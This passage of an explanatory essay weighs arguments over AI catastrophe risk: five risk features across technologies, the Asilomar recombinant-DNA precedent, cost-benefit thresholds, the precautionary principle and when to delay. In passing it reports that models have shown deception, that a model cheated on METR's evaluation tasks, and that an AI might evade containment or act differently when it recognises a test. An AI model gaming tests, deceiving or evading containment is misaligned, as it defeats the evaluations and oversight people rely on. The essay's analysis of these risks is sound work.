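Evidence of resistance to correction is mixed. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in 2025 that leading models had shown some deception. They regard it as an engineering problem because developers can examine a model's internals and better AI also helps to detect deception. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating on METR's tasks is much less serious than resisting shutdown, but it makes tests less reliable for identifying models that would resist.

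As for building a successor, one critic reports that AI had written about 90 percent of the code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. That is substantial help, but research also involves choosing questions and judging results. In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe two case studies from August 2026 as early evidence that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. METR's experience with evaluations designed by AIs also suggests this. Some parts of the loop that the AI Futures Project expects are in place, but the loop is incomplete.

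The table applies the five features to AI and to other technologies that people have feared. Nanotechnology has two rows because the products in shops have almost nothing in common with the self-copying machines people feared.

| | Acts on its own | Fast | Copies itself | Resists correction | Helps build its successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | No | Yes, in an accident | No | No | No |
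| Genetically modified crops | No | No | Yes, by seed and pollen | Slightly, if they cross with wild plants | No |
| Engineered pathogens | Partly: they spread without direction | Days to weeks | Yes | Yes, by evolving | Only by mutation |
| Nanotechnology on sale (coatings, sunscreen) | No | No | No | No | No |
| Self-copying nanomachines (imagined) | Yes | Unknown | Yes | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| AI in 2026 | Yes, on tasks of up to about a week | Yes | Easily, when people run more copies | Some deception and cheating | Partly |

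Someone who judges technologies by these features can welcome reactors, accept modified crops, and worry about both engineered pathogens and AI while applying the same standard to all four. A reactor can fail badly, for example, but it won't look for a way around its containment building, as an AI might. This answers the simplest charge of a double standard against the AI Futures Project, but the table doesn't show that the features predict harm well.

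### Would the features have worked in the past?

The five features would have failed as a general guide to harm. Asbestos, leaded petrol, cigarettes, thalidomide and the gases that damaged the ozone layer have none of them, and all did serious harm. Nuclear weapons have only one, speed. Coal also has none, yet its smoke has killed far more people than nuclear reactors have. The features would have correctly cleared saccharin and food irradiation, but this is little evidence that the test works, because it clears nearly everything.

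The features are better predictors of harm that people can't stop once it has started. Settlers released rabbits in Australia in 1859, and officials brought in cane toads in 1935 to eat beetles. Both animals multiplied and spread on their own, and most attempts to control them failed. In 1988 a graduate student released a computer program that copied itself from machine to machine and disabled thousands of them within about a day. Forecasts of human extinction are about this kind of runaway harm, so the features are relevant to them. But these cases are only illustrations. There are too few of them to calculate a likelihood ratio, and they were chosen because they fit.

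People may also have written the list with AI in mind, in which case AI's high score would mean very little. But two of the features, self-improvement and self-copying, have an older history. Newport complains that talk of self-improving machines is a trope from the 1960s, and it does go back to a 1965 paper by the mathematician I. J. Good. When checking for a double standard, that age counts in the idea's favour, because Good could not have fitted it to modern language models. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy singled out robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology as especially dangerous because they might copy themselves. Since then nobody has built the nanomachines, and people have eaten modified crops for decades without demonstrated harm to their health, so self-copying alone was a poor warning sign, at least for crops.

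### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar conference

The best test of the list is an earlier technology that had some of the same features and frightened its own developers. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, creating what is called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium related to those in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and he postponed the experiment. In 1974 Berg and other leading biologists publicly asked researchers worldwide to hold off on the riskiest kinds of work.

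In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most experiments could go ahead under precautions that matched the suspected danger. Some experiments would require sealed laboratories, and others would require bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They postponed a few experiments, including work with the most dangerous pathogens. The American government issued rules along these lines in 1976.

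Someone applying the five features in 1975 would have flagged the technology of putting foreign genes into gut bacteria. The bacteria could copy themselves and spread without anyone directing them, and might have been impossible to recall after an escape. The warning also came from the people who knew the subject best and had the most to lose from a delay. Yet no known epidemic has come from these bacteria, and by 1982 diabetics could buy human insulin that such bacteria had made.

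Most of the evidence suggests that the precautions did not prevent a disaster. Researchers tested the fear directly by putting the DNA of a mouse virus into the bacteria and feeding them to mice, which did not catch the virus. From 1979 the government gradually relaxed its rules and laboratories did vastly more of this work, but the feared epidemic didn't happen. The danger from ordinary experiments was probably small all along, although that doesn't show that deliberately making a pathogen more harmful is safe.

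A consistent forecaster has to let this result affect her view of AI. Suppose she had given self-copying a likelihood ratio of 6, because 60 percent of the disastrous technologies she knew of had it and 1 of the 10 harmless ones did. Adding recombinant DNA to the harmless group makes that 2 of 11, so the ratio falls to 0.6 / (2/11), or about 3.3. She must use the lower figure for AI too, unless she can name how AI differs and would apply the same distinction to other technologies.

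She should also discount the argument that AI must be dangerous because its own builders are frightened. It is some evidence of danger when experts warn against their own interests, but Berg and his colleagues were also frightened in 1974, reasonably given what they knew, and the danger proved small. The most important difference may be that the danger they feared was easier to test. Bacteria don't change their behaviour because they are being tested, so the result of the mouse experiment could be taken at face value. If an AI can recognise a test and act accordingly, a good result is weaker evidence of safety.

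### Three tests for an argument

The quickest way to check an argument for a double standard is to swap in another technology's name, as with ITIF's argument and the atomic bomb. Slate Star Codex similarly proposes testing a statistical argument that the Gospels are true by seeing whether it works equally well for Mormonism. The AI Futures Project's warning against confusing uncertainty with safety doesn't pass this test by itself, because opponents of nuclear power could have used the same words. The group distinguishes AI from nuclear power by further claiming that AI could become an adversary. Its argument has to rest mostly on that claim, so critics should focus there.

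A forecaster could also check for a double standard by writing down which features matter, and how much, before looking at any technology. A colleague would then describe several technologies to her without naming them. "It spreads by itself, its makers can't fully predict what it will do, and they disagree about the danger" fits both AI and recombinant DNA in 1975. If she rates the risk as high from that description but low after learning that it refers to bacteria with recombinant DNA, she should be able to name the new fact that changed her mind. The fact that the bacteria turned out to be harmless doesn't count, because nobody knew it in 1975.

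Finally, she should say in advance what would change her mind. The AI Futures Project partly does this. It agrees that ordinary security measures might work indefinitely if AI stayed fairly unintelligent and never pursued its own goals, so a lasting failure to build capable agents would count against its fears.

The answer is less obvious for Narayanan and Kapoor, because they tell readers in their guide that neither a disappointing model nor a new breakthrough should change their views much. They do suggest watching how quickly people adopt AI for consequential work. They have also made two predictions that could prove wrong: that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. According to one 2026 account, language models had already passed the median member of the public at forecasting, and a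 simple extrapolation suggested they would match superforecasters by mid-2027.

Even that might not count as a failure. The prediction allowed for teams of people with "simple automated tools", and the guide adds that advances in AI will often improve human abilities too. If the people in the comparison may use the newest AI, that AI can rarely beat them by much, since they can copy its answer. The prediction can be properly tested only if both sides agree beforehand which tools the people may use.

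## How probable must a disaster be before precautions are justified?

A family that puts the chance of a serious fire in the next ten years at 1 percent should still spend $20 on a smoke alarm. In the same way, someone who doubts that AI will cause a disaster may have good reason to guard against one. Whether a precaution is justified depends on how probable the disaster is, how bad it would be, and what the precaution would cost and achieve.

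### The action threshold

Suppose a disaster has probability p and would cause a loss L. A precaution costs C and prevents a share s of the expected loss. It is worth taking if

p × L × s > C

Dividing both sides by L × s gives the lowest probability that justifies it:

p > C / (L × s)

A 1 percent risk that AI kills everyone could justify one precaution but not another, as two invented examples show. Both count only the loss to Americans and value each life at $10 million, which *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) gives as a standard figure in American safety policy. A programme of testing AI models costs $10 per person and prevents 1 percent of the expected loss. Its benefit per person is 0.01 × $10 million × 0.01 = $1,000, or 100 times its cost. A long moratorium on more capable AI costs each person $5,000 a year in lost income for 20 years, or $100,000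 altogether, and prevents half of the expected loss. Its benefit per person is 0.01 × $10 million × 0.5 = $50,000, or half its cost.

| Chance of disaster | Benefit of testing (cost $10) | Benefit of moratorium (cost $100,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $100: worth it | $5,000: not worth it |
| 1% | $1,000: worth it | $50,000: not worth it |
| 10% | $10,000: worth it | $500,000: worth it |

Testing is justified if the probability of disaster is above 0.01 percent, and the moratorium if it is above 2 percent. Two forecasters who estimate the probability at 0.1 and 10 percent can therefore agree to pay for testing. They would disagree about the moratorium, as would the two groups in the 2022 tournament, whose median estimates of extinction by AI were 0.38 and 3 percent.

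People argue far more about the probability of disaster (p) than about the share of the expected loss that a precaution would prevent (s), which matters just as much. If a moratorium in one country mostly moved the work abroad and prevented only 5 percent of the expected loss, the probability needed to justify it would rise from 2 to 20 percent.

Jones, an economist at Stanford, calculates how much a country should spend to reduce the risk of a disaster. He assumes that the danger comes in ten years, that spending can remove at most half of it, and that spending a whole year's national income would remove a quarter of it. With a 1 percent risk, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of national income every year for the decade. The figure is 23.2 percent for a 2 percent risk, 8.3 percent for a 0.5 percent risk, and zero for a 0.1 percent risk.

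The testing programme was justified at a 0.1 percent risk only because it was so effective. On Jones's assumptions, $10 per person would remove less than a hundredth of 1 percent of the risk, rather than a whole percent. Nobody has measured how much spending reduces the risk, so two people who both put it at 0.1 percent could still disagree about whether to spend anything.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, likewise find that a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to eliminate a risk of about 1 percent. This doesn't show that any programme costing that much would work.

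### What each mistake costs

The threshold can also be written in terms of the two ways to be wrong. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, meaning a precaution against a danger that wasn't real, and M the cost of a missed warning. Acting is better when p × M > (1 − p) × F, or

p / (1 − p) > F / M

If a needless precaution and a missed warning do equal harm, precautions are justified only when the danger is more likely than not. If a missed warning does 99 times as much harm, a probability of 1 percent is enough. A count of past false alarms, such as Hansen and Tickner's, can help estimate the probability of danger, but the threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

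Public health has long worked this way. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* quotes the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill, who wrote in 1965 that he might restrict a drug for morning sickness on relatively slight evidence, because being wrong would do little harm. He wanted fair evidence before replacing a suspect oil in a workplace, and very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes or fatty food. Courts also vary the standard of proof. Most criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, while many civil courts require only that a claim be more likely than not.

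The harm a mistake would cause should affect what people do about AI, but not the probability they state. Similarly, a juror who thinks a defendant is 70 percent likely to be guilty should vote to acquit, but she doesn't have to believe he is innocent. A forecaster who reports 10 percent instead of 1 percent because extinction would be so terrible has already included the loss in p, so anyone who then multiplies p by L counts it twice. In the table above, that double counting would wrongly justify the moratorium. A sceptic who reports zero to discourage bad laws makes the opposite mistake.

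One writer who worries about AI argues that the burden of proof depends on what would go wrong. Someone investing their savings in AI companies needs evidence that progress will continue, because they lose money if it stops. Someone who dismisses the danger of advanced AI needs evidence that progress will stop, because the danger comes if it continues. That is a sensible rule for deciding what to do, but both people are looking at the same trend and should give the same probability that it will continue.

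### The precautionary principle

Many laws and treaties deal with uncertain dangers through the precautionary principle, which has weak and strong forms. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) gives the Rio Declaration of 1992 as an example of the weak form. Under it, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Environmentalists meeting in 1998 went further in the Wingspread Declaration, which puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risky activity. Participants at a conference on Europe's seas declared that if an activity's worst case is serious enough, even a small doubt about its safety is sufficient to stop it.

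Sunstein, an American legal scholar, considers the weak form a truism, though a useful one when companies demand proof of harm before accepting any rules. He suggests matching the response to the strength of the evidence, starting with more research when evidence is weak and moving to public warnings and then controls as it gets stronger. The strong form, he argues, "leads in no direction at all", because there are risks on every side and so it forbids both regulating and not regulating. Long trials protect patients from harmful drugs but deprive others of drugs that would have saved them. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. A strict limit on arsenic in tap water may bankrupt small water companies and leave their customers drinking from private wells that contain more arsenic.

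He thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people look at one danger at a time. They also notice a new harm more readily than a benefit they never received. People could judge AI in the same way. If a moratorium delayed new medicines and one extra person in 1,000 died as a result, that would add $10,000 per person to its cost and raise the probability of disaster needed to justify it from 2 to 2.2 percent.

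*Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs, 2011) defends the strong form because it makes firms research the dangers of their own products, which they often have little reason to do otherwise. The European Environment Agency reports that makers of leaded petrol had a virtual monopoly on research into its effects from 1925 until the 1970s. Public funders can neglect dangers too. Over two decades the European Union spent about €28.5 billion on research into nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology, but only about 3 percent of that went to research on possible hazards. So there is a good case for making AI companies look for dangers and publish what they find. But requiring them to prove that no future system will cause a catastrophe would amount to a ban, because nobody could prove it.

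The agency's own version of the principle is more moderate. It allows regulators to act on less than proof, with the strength of evidence needed depending on the case, and requires them to weigh the pros and cons of both acting and not acting. The agency also warns against treating "no evidence of harm" as evidence of safety when nobody has done the research. Sunstein's objection doesn't apply to this version because this version doesn't forbid anything outright. It is close to the threshold formula but doesn't use numbers.

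When both action and inaction carry risks, one may be more open to surprise than the other. In 2013 Simon Grant and John Quiggin described a choice between a safe option and one that is "subject to unfavorable surprises". *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) gives a more exact rule. Suppose the second option looks slightly better in the situations people have thought of, but could turn out much worse in unforeseen ones. The rule favours the safe option if the possible loss from surprises, weighted by how seriously one takes them, exceeds the known advantage. A regulator can use this rule to escape Sunstein's paralysis if she can tell which option is more exposed to surprises. People disagree about which option that is for AI, because worried forecasters expect the worst surprises from the systems themselves, while critics of restrictions expect them from concentrating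 such systems in a few hands.

### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

The threshold C / (L × s) gets smaller as L grows, so a large enough loss seems to justify any precaution. Suppose a stranger demands $100 and threatens to kill a trillion people by magic if he doesn't get it. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that he is telling the truth faces an expected loss of 1,000 lives, and apparently ought to pay. If she refuses, he can threaten more people. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007, after Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven is a good reason to believe in God.

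Robin Hanson suggested that the probability should fall as the number of supposed victims rises, because very few people can ever decide the fate of a trillion others. If it falls in proportion, the stranger gains nothing by raising the number. Another reply is that paying him might be just as likely to cause the deaths as to prevent them, since there is no evidence either way.

Other philosophers would change how we make decisions. One proposal is to cap how bad any outcome can be considered, but then another billion deaths would hardly matter when an outcome was already near the cap. Another is to ignore probabilities below some cutoff, such as one in a billion. But if a million factories each imposed an independent one-in-two-billion risk of the same disaster, the total risk would be about one in 2,000, and a regulator who assessed each factory separately would ignore all of the risks.

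Narayanan and Kapoor see a similar danger in arguments about AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they point out that some people give extinction an immense negative value because it would prevent every future life. Avoiding extinction would then always have to be everyone's top priority, however small the risk.

Precautions are usually defended on the grounds that the probability of disaster isn't tiny. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that even a 1 percent chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive is a credible risk that justifies precautions. This argument works for anyone who accepts the 1 percent estimate, but it doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor, who think such estimates, large or small, have no sound basis.

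Jones's calculation shows that the case for precautions doesn't have to be a mugging. He counts only people alive today, values their lives at the figure agencies already use, and recommends spending nothing at a risk of 0.1 percent, which the stranger's argument would never do. The case for precautions becomes a mugging if it counts future people without limit. If 1,000 future people counted for every living one, the probability needed to justify a moratorium would fall from 2 percent to about 0.002 percent, far below the median forecast of either group in the tournament. The groups' disagreement about the probability would then no longer matter, and the argument would depend almost entirely on how much weight future people deserve.

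### What a government has to justify

Narayanan and Kapoor's political objection is that a government may not limit people's freedom based on an estimate it can't justify. This objection would apply even if the expected benefits were large. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they add that nobody knows how to weigh a violation of this principle in a cost-benefit analysis. They report that some of the opposition to California's AI safety bill in 2024 came from scholars who thought the government was exceeding its authority. They also put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, because those people are asking to limit freedom.

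But governments often restrict people without a reliable probability of harm. The American Clean Air Act requires limits on pollution with "an adequate margin of safety", and in a case about lead, a court ruled that regulators didn't need a medical consensus that the effects were clearly harmful. European food law allows temporary restrictions while scientists are uncertain about a possible harm. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, compares AI with nuclear escalation. Only one war has involved nuclear weapons, yet governments still have to judge how a decision would change the odds of another nuclear war.

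These precedents show that a restriction can be legitimate without a precise estimate. But regulators already knew that lead was poisonous in large amounts and were unsure about small ones, whereas nobody has seen an AI come close to wiping out humanity. The objection is therefore fairly strong against a ban that rests only on a forecast of extinction. It is much weaker against security rules for AI agents, because some have already broken into real computer systems.

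The objection also overlooks the people exposed to the danger. A company that releases a risky system because it believes the system is safe is also acting on a controversial belief, and people who never agreed to the consequences may bear them. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a government needs a better justification for coercing people than for leaving a company alone. But liberal governments accept some duty to prevent such risks. For example, they ban drunk driving whether or not the driver crashes.

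In a more recent essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, from May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that precaution is sometimes warranted. But they want a stronger justification when a measure restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens companies for what others might do with their products, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They regard American export controls on chips as modest. They would rather protect likely targets, for example by helping hospitals fix their software and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

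They also give an example of the harm a false alarm can do. The American government once restricted exports of encryption software because it feared that criminals would use it, and it investigated a programmer for releasing some. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid these restrictions, and encryption went on to make online banking and shopping possible. An official who weighed only the benefits of encryption visible at the time would have underestimated the harm of restricting it.

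### When to wait

A government or company that is unsure can sometimes wait for better evidence. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open while information arrives "quasi-option value", an idea that *Metis AI* (2026) traces to Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's 1974 work. This benefit matters most when one of the choices is irreversible.

Publishing the full contents of an AI model is irreversible, because nobody can recall the copies. Suppose that doing so would bring $10 billion in benefits if the model is harmless and cause $100 billion in damage if it is dangerous, and that the chance of danger is 5 percent. The expected value of releasing it now, in billions, is

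0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5

Waiting a year would reduce the benefits to $9 billion. If tests during that year showed for certain whether the model was dangerous, the company could release it only if it was harmless, which gives

0.95 × 9 = 8.55

So the company should wait, even though releasing the model now would be better than never releasing it. But if the tests would reveal nothing, releasing after a year is worth 0.95 × 9 − 0.05 × 100 = 3.55 billion dollars, and the delay wastes almost a billion dollars.

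Waiting doesn't produce information by itself. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how firms adopt AI, argues that waiting keeps a firm's options open but teaches it nothing about using AI in its own business, while a small trial teaches it something before it makes a large commitment. A regulator could similarly allow a limited release to a few thousand users, as long as the possible harm is small enough to contain.

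For AI development as a whole, the value of delay depends on how quickly safety research reduces the danger. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a company whose government promises to keep the risk of catastrophe below about 1 percent a month and to delay progress by no more than a year so that a rival can't catch up. His figures come from the AI Futures Project's judgments, not measurements. In his model, development at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe.

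The government can keep the first promise only if safety research cuts the danger from the final system by a factor of 57, which means halving it nearly six times. Even with all of the company's computing power, that would take about 17 months. The company has at most 30 months, the original 18 plus the year's delay. If safety research were half as productive as Gan assumes, it would need about 34 months, and the government could not keep both promises.

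How the company uses the delay also matters. In Gan's model, each advance to a stronger system adds danger, and so does every month that an existing system stays in use. A pause stops the advances, but the monthly danger continues. If the company only serves customers during the pause, it ends the pause with no more protection than before. The paper's best-known alternative to full speed, which Gan calls "learn-then-replay", first devotes all computing power to safety and then repeats the original development path. Because computing power has grown by then, development needs a smaller share of it, and the rest can still be used to improve safety. At the lowest research productivity for which this plan keeps both promises, an 8 percent risk of catastrophe remains and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services.

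Delay can also remove the option to act. If a country pauses AI development and a rival overtakes it, it may lose the ability to influence how anyone develops AI. A government that waits for proof before restricting open models may find that dangerous ones are already on thousands of computers. Restrictions can be hard to reverse as well, and Narayanan and Kapoor fear a permanent expansion of government power. A law that expires after two years unless legislators renew it would reduce that danger, but there is no similar way to withdraw a published model.
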